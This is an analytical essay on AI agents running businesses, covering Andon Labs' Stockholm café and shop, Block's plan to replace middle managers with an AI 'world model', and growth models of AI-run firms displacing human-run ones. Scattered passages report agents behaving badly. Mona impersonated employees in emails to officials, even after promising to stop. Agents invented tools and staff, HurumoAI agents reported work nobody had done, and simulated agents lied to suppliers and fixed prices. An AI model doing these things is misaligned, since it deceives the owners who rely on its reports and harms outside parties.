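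Mona's orders were often wrong. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the mistakes happen because Mona loses its record of an order once that order drops out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

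Mona also messaged the baristas in the middle of the night. As an AI agent, it had no off-hours, and it evidently did not consider when the baristas were off work.

Business had not picked up by November. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

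The size of the café explains part of that comparison. Business Today reports that Mona starts up about every half hour to check its email and tasks, which would be about 48 times a day whether or not anyone buys coffee. If ten customers spent $8 each, an AI bill of $80 would use up all the revenue, leaving nothing for beans, wages or rent. With 300 customers spending the same amount each, that bill would be about 3% of revenue. A full-time human manager would also cost more than $80 a day, but a café with ten customers would probably not have one, and the owner would do the ordering after closing time.

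### Forgetting, misjudging and making things up

Some of these troubles are common in new businesses. Owners overspend on setting up, rent premises they can't afford and misjudge how much bread they will sell. Business Today describes a visitor who walked past Andon Café twice because the sign was easy to miss, which could happen to any café. A human owner might also have hired somebody who was always late.

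Forgetting is a problem more distinctive of AI agents. People forget orders too, but few would buy thousands of gloves and have no memory of it. Such failures also look the easiest to fix, because ordinary software can keep a list of stock. Claudius did better once it could see what its stock had cost. But a record helps only if the agent consults it, and Luna did not look at the staff handbook it had written until somebody told it to.

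Better records are less help in correcting poor judgement. The happy-hour agent had all the figures it needed to see that $50,000 of credit for $1,000 was a bad deal. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped counter a stream of exploitative requests, and Anthropic had some success with firmer instructions. But too much pressure to make money may lead agents to exploit others. In simulations, newer models have lied to suppliers and fixed prices.

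Some agents also invented facts about their own work. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. When a founder of Andon Labs challenged it, the agent named the tool and listed its settings. Another agent, asked who made sure prices were fair, described a four-person pricing team and then made up names for its members. PYMNTS, citing an NBC report, said Luna made false statements about tea and about the shop's lease.

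False reports are especially damaging when they concern whether work is finished, because an owner relies on them to decide what to do next. In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff created HurumoAI, a start-up staffed with AI agents. The agents supervised a human intern and gave Ratliff progress reports about work that nobody had done, such as user tests. Human managers may also exaggerate progress, but usually some work has been done.

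Mona's worst lapse was emailing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee when it applied for a licence to sell alcohol. It had concluded that they would take a real person more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon sent another message in a different colleague's name. Mona may have been dishonest, or it may have forgotten the promise, as it lost track of the gloves. Andon Labs says that deception can be hard to tell apart from forgetfulness in its agents. The owner needs to know which it was, because a permanent note might prevent a forgotten promise but would do little about an agent that breaks promises when it suits the business.

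### No human-run shop for comparison

None of these businesses was compared with an identical one run by a person, so the trials can reveal strange mistakes but cannot measure how much better or worse an AI is than the manager a firm would otherwise have hired. Fortune reports that Petersson has argued people could hardly run the vending machine better, but testing that would require a person to run an identical machine for the same customers. A human manager might also have failed to earn enough at Andon Market to cover its rent, or to attract more than ten customers a day to a quiet street in Stockholm.

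The publicity makes sales hard to interpret. Many people visit Andon Café to pick up the phone and talk to Mona, so some of its revenue comes from curiosity and may not last. Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt and sees little purpose in it beyond marketing Andon Labs. Fame can also lower profits. Customers at the technology companies tried to trick the vending machines several times a day, which helps find weaknesses but is much worse than what an ordinary shop faces.

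The agents also had more help than their accounts show. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market, obtained permits and legally employs the staff. It also read the vending agents' messages and stopped some before they were sent, including an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms to a snack business. In Project Vend, Andon Labs charged for physical work but answered questions for free. A company using such an agent without a team of researchers would have to pay for that advice and supervision or go without.

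On the other hand, the models were not the best available. Andon Labs promised in April to replace Luna's model as better ones came out, but in August Luna still ran on Sonnet 4.6. In CEO-Bench, a simulated software company, Sonnet 4.6 lost almost all of its starting money even in its best run, while the newer Claude Fable 5 had the best result of any model. A shop run by a newer model might do much better, though better pricing would not solve the problem of customers being unable to find the door.

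Putting an AI in charge of an established business would allow a fairer comparison, because investors could compare the company's results with those under its previous human managers. They would still have to allow for changes in the market and any help the AI received. Skyfall AI, another start-up, planned to buy a company and appoint an AI chief executive, but it is unclear whether the purchase has gone ahead.

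## Can a large company replace its middle managers with AI?

The payments company Block is testing AI management on a much larger scale than a shop or a café. It still has a human chief executive, Jack Dorsey, but he wants AI to do much of the coordinating that middle managers do. Block owns Square, which shops and restaurants use to take payments, and Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money. In February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would dismiss about 4,000 people. Nearly five weeks later, he and Roelof Botha, a Block board member and partner at the investment firm Sequoia, published an essay explaining Dorsey's plan.

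### A company organised around a model of itself

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha treat hierarchy as a way of routing information. They think a leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organisation needs layers of managers, and each layer slows information down. They trace this arrangement back to the Roman army, but their example fits the limit only loosely, since a centurion had ten groups of eight soldiers under him and a legion had ten cohorts.

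Block's staff mostly work remotely, so their decisions, plans, designs and code are already recorded. AI would use these records to maintain what Dorsey and Botha call a "world model" of the company, a constantly updated picture of what each team is building and what is delaying it. Employees would get this information from the model instead of from a manager.

A second model would cover Block's customers, using their transactions. If it predicted that a restaurant would run short of cash in a quiet season, software could put together a short-term loan and offer it before the owner asked, without a product manager having designed the offer. If the software failed because Block lacked something it required, staff would learn what to build next. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world", but a transaction records what people did but not why. A drop in card sales could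 mean that a restaurant is losing customers or has closed for a fortnight to repair the kitchen.

Three kinds of job would remain. Individual contributors would build and run one part of the system. "Directly responsible individuals" would each take charge of a problem that cuts across teams. One of them might spend 90 days trying to keep certain merchants from leaving Square, with authority to draw on the lending team and others. Player-coaches would help colleagues develop while still writing code or designing products.

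Under Dorsey and Botha's plan, people would also handle whatever the model cannot perceive, such as whether two parties trust each other. People would still make ethical decisions, deal with unfamiliar situations and make choices where a mistake could ruin the company. The plan therefore removes a layer of managers but still relies on human judgement, and Dorsey and Botha expect parts of it to break before they work.

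According to the newsletter Savvymonk, Dorsey wants only two or three layers between himself and any employee, down from five. If 6,000 people worked under him and every manager had the same number of direct reports, five layers would require about 1,500 managers with four direct reports each. Three layers would require about 700 managers with eight or nine each, and two layers about 340 with 18 each. Even with two layers, several hundred people would still have direct reports, whatever their job titles.

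### The results so far

The February cut reduced Block's workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. The company completed the restructuring in the second quarter, with $495 million in charges, according to Observer. Dorsey had said he preferred one large cut to repeated rounds, but Observer also mentions a reported second round of layoffs in early November.

Block's results since then look good. The table combines figures from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) with press reports on the third quarter. Adjusted operating income excludes restructuring and legal charges, among other items.

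| Quarter | Gross profit, change on a year earlier | Operating income | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +18% | $409 million | $480 million |
| Q4 2025 | +24% | $485 million | $588 million |
| Q1 2026 (cuts announced) | +27% | −$172 million | $728 million |
| Q2 2026 | +25% | $447 million | $864 million |
| Q3 2026 | +22% | $428 million | $923 million |

IBTimes Australia's *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat* reports that Block's adjusted operating income nearly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the unadjusted figure rose only 5 per cent. Most of the charges that held down the unadjusted figure were for legal claims, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), so the gap is weak evidence of how well the new organisation works. Losses on loans and other money owed by customers rose 66 per cent to $602 million,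 CNA (2026) reported.

### Better coordination, more lending or lower wages

Block's rapid growth in gross profit began while it still had all its managers. Gross profit grew by 24 per cent in the last quarter before the cuts, up from 14 per cent two quarters earlier. Growth has slowed since the start of 2026, and Block forecasts 15 per cent for the fourth quarter. The slowdown does not show that the reorganisation hurt, since each quarter is now compared with a stronger one a year earlier.

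Much of the growth in Block's gross profit came from lending. In the second quarter, gross profit was $629 million higher than a year before, and $387 million of the increase came from a category in which Cash App's consumer loans drove the growth. In the first quarter, the amount lent through Cash App Borrow, which makes short-term loans, nearly tripled as Block made more customers eligible, according to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). Block counts losses on bad loans as an operating expense, so they don't reduce gross profit.

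Block's adjusted operating income was $443 million higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and losses on loans and similar debts rose by about $240 million, which explains about $340 million of the increase. Block's other costs must therefore have fallen by about $100 million. Product development alone cost about $80 million less. The cuts probably saved more than this, because a company growing this fast would normally have spent more on staff.

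Cutting middle managers reduces wage costs and raises profit immediately, even if the remaining employees coordinate worse than before. If two teams then build the same product because nobody noticed the overlap, the waste may take a year or more to show up in the accounts.

Some of Block's growth outside that lending-led category fits Dorsey's explanation. Gross profit from payments and related services grew 11 per cent in each of the last three quarters of 2025, then 15 and 18 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026. But these services include "buy now, pay later", another form of credit, and Block had invested in its sales force throughout 2025.

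### Too many staff to begin with?

Former employees and analysts have offered a simpler explanation for the cuts. Block's workforce grew from about 4,000 at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to Futurism's *Jack Dorsey Isn't Telling the Real Story About Block's AI Layoffs*. Aaron Zamost, Square's former head of communications, argued that cuts to the policy team and to diversity roles looked like ordinary cost-cutting. Dorsey admits that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because Square and Cash App had separate organisations, but he says he fixed that in 2024.

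Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, responds to the critics by pointing to gross profit per employee. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that this figure stayed at about $500,000 while the company expanded, then rose to $1 million in 2025. It would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets, but most of that last increase would come from having fewer employees. Dividing the same gross profit among 6,000 people instead of 10,000 raises the figure from $1 million to about $1.7 million, even if nobody becomes more productive.

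The savings Block had reported from AI were also smaller than the cut. In September 2025 its AI agent, Goose, was on course to save 25 per cent of employees' time that year, according to Observer. At that rate, 7,500 people could do the work of 10,000, but Block kept fewer than 6,000. The tools have improved since, and Block may have dropped some work. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have to take on more in the near term.

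Fortune reported that Dorsey said he wanted to be "ahead of" the change, which suggests that he was partly betting on future gains. Other executives have made the same bet. The Star's *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey which found that layoffs attributed to AI were made almost entirely in anticipation of future gains.

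Block's strongest evidence that AI is helping comes from programming. By mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to Block's live software as in January. If Block cut engineers by the same 40 per cent as the whole workforce, the total number of changes still rose by about half. In the first quarter, changes were also more than 70 per cent less likely to cause incidents than a year earlier. An agent called Builderbot made 15 per cent of the changes, and a person decided only whether to release them.

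These figures have weaknesses, since splitting one large change into five small ones would raise the count and probably lower the number of incidents per change. They also measure how well AI does engineers' work rather than managers'. A company could write code 2.5 times as fast and still have nobody to notice that two teams are working from incompatible plans.

### How to tell the explanations apart

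To learn whether the world model can replace managers, Block would have to measure coordination directly. It could record how long decisions take when three teams must agree, how often teams duplicate work, and how many projects stall because one team is waiting for another. If AI coordinates better than managers did, these figures should improve even in parts of the business that do no lending.

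A staggered introduction of the model would be more convincing still. Block could remove a layer of managers from 40 teams and give only 20 of those teams, chosen at random, full access to the model. If both groups performed as well as before, the managers had been unnecessary and the AI had added little. If only the teams with full access did, the model was the reason. If Block later hired people to do the old coordinating work under new titles, that would suggest the work still needed people.

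Employees could say whether the model gives them what a manager used to, but most published accounts date from around the time of the layoffs and describe fear of losing a job more than working without a manager. Futurism's *Jack Dorsey's New Company Falling Apart*, citing Wired interviews, quotes one employee who called morale the worst in four years. Another objected to being forced to use AI: "If the tool were good, we'd all just use it." Fortune reported that an engineer hired to help developers adopt AI agents lost the job within weeks of joining.

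According to Futurism, Block required staff to send Dorsey weekly updates before the large cut, and he reportedly had AI summarise them. This bypassed the managers who would once have combined those updates, much as the planned world model is supposed to. But Dorsey was also accusing dismissed staff of "phoning it in", so employees had good reason to leave bad weeks out of their updates.

Block now has a commercial interest in other companies believing its account. In July it launched Buzz, a workspace shared by people and AI agents, and in November it introduced Builderlab, a platform that offers Buzz and related tools to other companies. Observer reports that some developers who ran Buzz themselves found it "full of bugs".

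### Other companies with fewer managers

Other companies besides Block are removing layers of management. Munis (2026), in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, partly to remove layers, and that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager. Meeting each of 50 people for half an hour a week would take a manager 25 hours, so many engineers on that team presumably spend little time with their manager.

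Neither case shows that AI took over the managers' work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained about well-meaning middle managers who wanted to put their "fingerprint on everything". If these managers were mainly slowing decisions down, Amazon could gain from removing them even without AI. Meta's engineers may need less supervision than most employees because they are unusually skilled.

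Companies that announce such cuts are also not typical, so a better test would follow many firms before and after they adopt AI and compare them with similar firms that do not. It would have to count managers, spans and layers separately, because a firm can cut managers by closing a division, which need not change anyone's span, or widen spans without removing a layer. Job titles can also mislead, since a player-coach at Block may supervise as many people as a manager once did but would not be counted as one. Bloom and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison for older software and found little effect on spans.

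AI agents make managers even harder to count. Ahuja expects more companies to put agents on their organisation charts, with employees responsible for training and deploying them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). She said that agents, like people, need context and have to understand goals that may change. An engineer who explains goals to six agents and checks their work is doing some of a manager's job. A company could therefore employ fewer managers while its staff spend more time managing.

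### Zappos, Valve and Spotify

Companies tried to do without managers long before they had AI to replace them. The online shoe retailer Zappos abolished management titles under a system called Holacracy, and many of its employees left. Valve, which makes video games, had no formal hierarchy but found this hard to sustain beyond a few hundred people. The music service Spotify became known for small teams drawn from several departments, then moved back towards conventional management as it grew.

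Dorsey and Botha think these experiments failed because nothing could replace managers in passing on information. This explanation fits Valve best. In a company of several hundred people without managers, employees can't all keep track of each other's work. A system that kept them informed might let the company grow larger.

It is less convincing for Zappos, where the trouble showed up in people leaving. Some may have left because they could not find out what was going on. But the blogger carlotorniai argues in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy* that hierarchy also gives people predictability, status and a sense of identity. They know who decides and how to get promoted. An employee who has worked for five years towards becoming a manager loses that prospect when the company abolishes the job, and better information doesn't restore it.

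### The rest of a middle manager's job

Dorsey and Botha's plan keeps much of what middle managers do besides passing on information, but divides it among different people. Player-coaches take over training, and directly responsible individuals set priorities. Splitting the job has some appeal, since a good engineer may be a good teacher but a poor strategist. But player-coaches also have products to build, and when a deadline approaches, they can easily postpone talking with a struggling colleague.

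Managers also correct the information they pass on. A team may report that a project is on schedule when its manager knows that the engineer who understands it is about to resign. The manager can warn her boss privately, without putting it in a document that the company's AI can read. A model built from company records would probably not detect the problem until the engineer resigned.

Carlotorniai asks who would check the model's priorities when they drift, and how an employee could challenge its recommendation without a formal route. In an ordinary company, someone who thinks her boss is wrong can appeal to the boss's boss. Block's plan reserves high-stakes decisions for people, but someone first has to recognise that a decision is high-stakes. For example, a small change to loan approval rules may look routine until customers stop repaying their loans.

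The plan is least clear about conflicts. One directly responsible individual might have 90 days to stop merchants from leaving Square, while another has 90 days to reduce losses on loans. The first would want to offer struggling merchants easier credit, and the second would want to offer them less. Both have authority to draw on the lending team, and both have read the same model, so more information won't settle their disagreement. Dorsey could decide for them, but with so few layers below him, he would have to settle many such disputes.

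## Could AI-run firms drive out human-run ones, and how quickly?

If Block really can coordinate its work with far fewer managers, other payments companies will have to copy it or risk losing customers to it. The prediction that AI-run firms will take over whole industries extends this reasoning. An AI-run firm makes a product more cheaply than its rivals, or a better one at the same cost. It then cuts its prices or invests the extra profit, so it grows faster than they do and gains market share. The rivals have to adopt AI management themselves or shrink until they close.

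The first step has not happened yet, since the AI-run shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm have lost money. Later steps can fail too. A firm may save money but be unable to expand, or its rivals may catch up before losing many customers. If every step succeeds, how quickly AI-run firms drive out human-run ones depends mostly on how much faster they grow.

### From 1 per cent to half the market

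Let *s* be AI-run firms' share of an industry's sales, and suppose their sales grow faster than those of human-run firms by a rate *g*. Their share then follows

d*s*/d*t* = *g* *s*(1−*s*)

AI-run firms' share rises slowly at first because there are few of them to grow. It rises fastest when it reaches one half, then slows because few human-run firms are left to lose customers.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio of AI-run firms' sales to human-run firms' sales. At a share of 1 per cent, AI-run firms sell $1 for every $99 that human-run firms sell. To reach half the market, they have to sell as much as human-run firms, so the ratio must grow 99-fold. If the ratio grows at a steady rate *g*, that takes ln 99/*g* years, or about 4.6/*g*.

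| Extra growth per year (*g*) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 10% | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 25% | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 7 |

With an advantage of 10 per cent a year, AI-run firms would take 24 of the 46 years to reach a tenth of the market, and for most of that time they would look unimportant. Reaching half the market takes twice as long from a starting share of 0.01 per cent as from 1 per cent. But very small firms often grow much faster than 50 per cent a year (a shop that opens a second branch may double its sales), so the formula is a poor guide to the earliest years.

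### What the growth advantage depends on

Most of what a firm spends has little to do with management. Let *c* be the share of an industry's costs that goes on coordination, and *r* the fraction of it that an AI manager saves. If an AI-run firm charges the same price as its rivals, who just cover their costs, it makes an extra profit of *c* × *r* on every dollar of sales. Suppose it reinvests all of this, and needs *k* dollars of equipment, premises and stock for each extra dollar of yearly sales. If its rivals stay the same size,

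*g* = *cr*/*k*

The figures below are invented, and assume that AI halves the cost of coordination.

| | Coordination's share of costs | Capital per $1 of yearly sales | *g* | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agency | 40% | $0.20 | 100% | 5 |
| Chain of shops | 15% | $0.50 | 15% | 31 |
| Electricity company | 5% | $2.00 | 1.25% | 368 |

The same AI manager could therefore transform one industry within a few years and make almost no difference to who owns another. Investors could speed up the change by investing in AI-run firms. An AI-run firm could also use its savings to lower prices, and its growth would then depend on how readily customers switch.

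A fully automated firm would also save on workers' wages, which could be most of a translation agency's costs. But a human-run agency can use AI to translate too. If both do, those savings give neither an advantage, and only differences in how well they are managed would still matter.

### Why the best firms have not already won

Well-managed firms have competed with badly managed ones for centuries without driving them out. Syverson (2010) reviews the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* In the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. Some of this may reflect higher prices instead of greater efficiency, because most studies measure output by revenue. But a roughly twofold gap appears even among American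 plants that make cement, block ice or white bread, as Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) note in *Does Management Matter?*

More productive plants are more likely to survive, so competition drives out some of the less productive ones. But productivity leads also shrink. According to Syverson, a producer's productivity in one year predicts its productivity in the next with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8, so a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead after a year. At that rate, 8 to 33 per cent of the lead would remain after five years.

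Firms that grow faster than their rivals may never take over a market if their advantage shrinks over time. Suppose a group of firms with a 1 per cent share starts out growing 50 per cent a year faster than the rest, but this advantage shrinks by a fifth every year. The yearly advantages of 50, 40, 32 per cent and so on never add up to more than 250 per cent, so the group's share levels off at about 11 per cent. With a constant advantage, the group would have half the market after nine years.

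In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives a reason why good companies don't spread. Evolution needs things that vary, survive at different rates and copy themselves. Companies vary and sometimes go bankrupt, but they cannot copy themselves, because they are made of people. A spun-off division may have none of what made its parent successful, and an acquired company tends to keep its old habits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, similarly argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that much of a company's character comes from the people at the top, who can't be copied.

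Gwern goes too far in saying that corporations don't evolve. Syverson cites research finding that the shift of business from less to more productive firms contributed substantially to productivity growth. Still, this shift is much slower than one would expect if the best firm in each industry could copy itself.

### What happened in the Indian mills

An experiment in western India shows how hard it is to spread good management. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues offered free consulting to 66 textile firms, and 17 accepted. At some of these firms' plants, chosen at random, consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping to fix them. They introduced practices that are standard in richer countries, such as maintaining machines before they break down and recording defects in the cloth. The other plants got only the diagnosis.

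Productivity rose by an estimated 11 per cent and profit by about $230,000 a year. The profit figure is estimated from better quality, smaller stocks and higher output, because the owners would not share their accounts. The published version of the study, *Does Management Matter?* (2013), puts the productivity gain at 17 per cent in the first year. The changes cost less than $3,000 per firm, though consulting like this would normally have cost about $250,000.

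The most common reason firms had not made these changes before was that owners wrongly thought the changes would be unprofitable. Many believed their quality was already good, and it often was by the standards of nearby mills. Owners had never heard of some of the other practices. Even after the consultants convinced them, owners could take months to act, partly because they already worked an average of 68 hours a week.

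The better-managed mills had not driven out the rest, because they could not grow. Owners let only relatives make important decisions because they feared that outsiders would steal or take kickbacks and that the courts would not help recover the money. A firm's number of employees had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of brothers and sons its leading director had, but only 0.22 with the quality of its management. The best-managed firm had just one plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another. A 50 per cent tariff on imported fabric also protected badly managed mills from Chinese competitors.

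These figures allow a rough check on the growth formula. The average firm had $13 million of assets, so reinvesting an extra $230,000 a year would have raised its growth by less than 2 percentage points. At that rate, better-managed firms would need well over a century to go from 1 per cent of the market to half. But the firms that received the consulting opened more plants within three years. Better records let owners monitor the factory and trust their managers with more decisions, and some owners could visit three times a week instead of daily. The formula therefore understates the effect of better management on growth where a shortage of trusted managers limits it.

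*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on the same mills nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

Even within one company, some plants are managed better than others. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants for *What Drives Differences in Management?* and found that 40 per cent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Those practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. A fifth of the gap that Syverson reports, calculated in logarithms, is a difference of about 14 per cent in output. That would be a large advantage in a business with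 thin margins, but most of the gap between more and less productive plants has other causes.

### Which barriers copying would remove

An AI manager that a firm could copy would have solved several of the mills' problems. A firm would have kept its methods when a manager resigned. The owner with no brothers to run a second plant could have put a copy in charge of it, and the copy could have applied the same maintenance schedule from the first day. Copies could also help an American company bring its worst plant closer to the standard of its best.

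Copying would help less with trust. A copied AI manager would have no friends in the yarn trade to favor, but AI agents have lied to suppliers and invented progress reports, so an owner would still have reason to check its work. Copying also wouldn't persuade an owner who thinks his mill is fine as it is, and owners would still have to buy looms.

Copying would also help competitors. The mills' secrets stayed inside each firm partly because they depended on people. If a software company sells the same AI manager to everyone, a firm's lead lasts only until its rivals subscribe. Copying makes it easier for an AI-run firm to keep its advantage as it grows, but the firm needs something its rivals can't buy to stop them from gaining the same advantage.

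### How ride-hailing overtook New York's taxis

New York's taxi market shows how fast a new kind of firm can overtake an old one. The table uses average daily trips from the New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook*.

| | 2016 | 2017 | January to June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Lyft, Via and Juno | 253,864 | 435,337 | 600,601 |
| Yellow taxis | 359,265 | 310,950 | 296,295 |
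| Green taxis | 44,892 | 32,166 | 26,029 |
| Other hire cars | 108,092 | 91,462 | 80,259 |
| Ride-hailing's share | 33% | 50% | 60% |

For every 100 trips in other cars, there were about 50 ride-hailing trips in 2016 and 149 in early 2018. That implies a growth advantage of roughly 63 per cent a year. At that rate, ride-hailing's share would have reached 74 per cent a year later, which is the share that *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City* gives for 2019. Growth was even faster in the earlier years. Citing the same commission, Dey, Tirtha and colleagues (2022) report that daily ride-hailing trips rose from 60,000 in 2015 to 700,000 in 2018, while trips in yellow and green taxis fell from 450,000 to 285,000. Uber arrived in 2011, so ride-hailing companies took about six years to reach half the market.

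But a rising share can exaggerate how much business the old firms lose. Between 2016 and early 2018, ride-hailing gained about 347,000 trips a day, while everyone else lost 110,000. At least two-thirds of ride-hailing's growth therefore expanded the market. The city still had 13,587 licensed yellow taxis, as many as before, although each carried fewer passengers.

Several things made this unusually quick. Drivers brought their own cars, so Uber could expand without buying any. The city fixed the number of yellow taxis and set their fares, while ride-hailing companies set their own fares and could keep adding drivers. Investors also covered years of losses. An AI-run firm that had to buy its own vehicles, or obey the same limits as its competitors, would grow more slowly.

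The taxis had access to similar technology. Passengers could request a yellow or green taxi through approved apps, but even the neighbourhood that used them most averaged only about 73 requests a day. Such an app is useful to drivers or passengers only if enough of the other group uses it. So established firms may fall behind even when they can buy the same software.

Ride-hailing companies used software to assign and price trips, but they were not AI-run firms, because people set their strategy. Using software to match drivers with passengers probably helped them keep their drivers busier than taxi drivers in some cities.

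### Why established firms may change hands less than managers

AI management could spread without putting many firms out of business. An established firm could put an AI in charge and keep its workers, premises and customers. In the share formula, this adds a second term:

d*s*/d*t* = *g* *s*(1−*s*) + *m*(1−*s*)

Here *m* is the rate at which human-run firms convert to AI management. With *g* at 10 per cent and no conversion, AI-run firms take 46 years to go from 1 per cent to half the market. If 5 per cent of the remaining human-run business also converts each year, they take about nine years. About two-thirds of that increase in market share comes from firms that converted, and the rest from AI-run firms growing faster. Whether a firm converts or loses to a competitor that has converted matters a great deal to its owner, but may make little difference to its middle managers.

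Physical capital favours converting existing firms to AI management over replacing them with AI-run start-ups. A start-up with a better manager cannot quickly replace an electricity company's power stations, but the company can keep its power stations and replace its managers. Investors could also buy a firm to convert it. However, Bloom and colleagues say that private-equity firms and consultants usually need 18 months to three years to turn a company around, and an AI manager would still have to deal with the old software and the staff's old habits.

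Customers' trust also protects firms with a long record. A customer can judge a translation in minutes, but may not find out for thirty years whether a life insurer pays. An AI-run insurer could charge less from the start and still wait a long time for customers, unless an established company guaranteed its policies.

Incumbents also have data. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable once workers are easy to copy. He points out that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records behind it. Data helps incumbents only if they use it. A shop chain with twenty years of sales records in five incompatible systems may learn less from them than a newcomer learns from one year of clean records.

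Tasks that still need people set another limit. Suppose a mortgage takes ten days, eight for paperwork and two waiting for a surveyor to visit the house. Even if AI does the paperwork instantly, the mortgage still takes two days, so the lender is at most five times as fast. A human-run lender that cuts its paperwork to one day needs three days in total, and many customers won't care about the difference. Rules that require a licensed professional or a human director have a similar effect.

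Whether incumbents will convert is harder to predict. Only about a quarter of the Indian firms accepted free help that turned out to be very profitable. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need it or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week. An AI manager should be easier to try, since an owner can put one in charge of a single site for a month. The consultants similarly tested maintenance on a few machines before extending it to the whole factory. But an owner can't learn from a small trial what happens when the AI runs everything, and may reasonably hesitate while AI agents still bankrupt some of the simulated companies they run.

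### Could one firm absorb the rest?

The share formula gives the combined market share of all AI-run firms, so they could have 99 per cent of a market and still be thousands of separate companies. To absorb the others, one company would need a lasting advantage over the other AI-run firms, such as a better model that its owner did not share.

Patel considers a more direct route, in which the first fully automated firm might bring one activity after another in-house until it ran the whole economy. A firm that can create a copy for any task has little reason to pay another firm's profit margin. But AI may cut the cost of buying from other firms just as much, as with Coase's telephone. If it does, this argument doesn't show that firms will get bigger.

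Central planning is also more feasible than it used to be. Gwern describes how Soviet economists developed mathematical methods for allocating resources but lacked the computing power to plan a whole economy with them. Companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as routing vehicles or scheduling work in data centres. Retailers such as Walmart already plan on a scale that only governments once did.

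A planner lacks a reliable way to find out that its plan is wrong. Gwern distinguishes two kinds of learning. Planning inside a firm is fast and uses information well, but it can pursue the wrong thing very efficiently. Learning through profit and bankruptcy is slow and wasteful. When a company fails after a billion decisions, nobody can tell which ones caused the failure. But bankruptcy does not depend on what the company believes about itself, so it exposes mistakes that appear in none of the company's internal reports.

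If the AI running a furniture company wrongly concludes that people want thinner mattresses, customers will buy thicker ones from competitors, and the company's sales will fall within months. If the company has no competitors, most people who need a mattress will buy a thin one, and the company will still make a profit. Its profit would then be a poor measure of how well it serves its customers.

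A giant firm could try to recreate competition internally. Patel suggests that it might give more money and computing to the departments that perform best. Two mattress departments could compete for the same customers, and this would reveal the mistake as long as head office let the customers decide. But head office would write the rules and could change them. And if copies of one model ran both departments, both might choose thin mattresses. An independent competitor could try something else without head office's permission.

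Patel thinks the balance could shift towards larger firms as AI makes their internal feedback faster, though he does not think a single giant firm is inevitable. For example, a firm could use test markets and frequent surveys to catch errors before they led to bankruptcy. This would help a giant firm correct its mistakes, but its customers would still need other firms to buy from.

Governments may stop the process before economic forces do. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated corporations, the largest companies have the most data on which management practices work, so they are best placed to start new firms. Huge conglomerates form, and regulators break up monopolies more boldly than in the past because splitting up automated firms usually does less harm to their efficiency. This makes sense if both halves can keep a copy of the same management system, since the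 halves of a human-run company cannot both keep the same chief executive.

### Forecasts of the pace

*Looking back from 2041* also gives a timetable, though explicitly not as a prediction. Companies begin reorganising their work around AI in the late 2020s. The first fully automated corporations appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks and not very successful. Over the next few years, many firms automate their management while keeping a human board and some human staff. In the mid and late 2030s, many slow adopters go out of business because they can't compete on price. Cheap general-purpose robots then replace workers in physical jobs, and by 2041 AI essentially runs a clear majority of new companies.

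For AI-run firms to go from 1 per cent of sales in 2032 to half in 2041, they would need a growth advantage of about 50 per cent a year, counting human-run firms that convert. That is a little slower than the rise of ride-hailing in New York, but it would have to happen across many industries at once, including those where newcomers can't rely on equipment their workers already own, as ride-hailing firms did with drivers' cars. The scenario also has companies using specialised AI systems briefly for particular tasks, and never general-purpose agents that act over long periods. That part already looks wrong, because the AI agent Luna has been running a shop for months, though badly.

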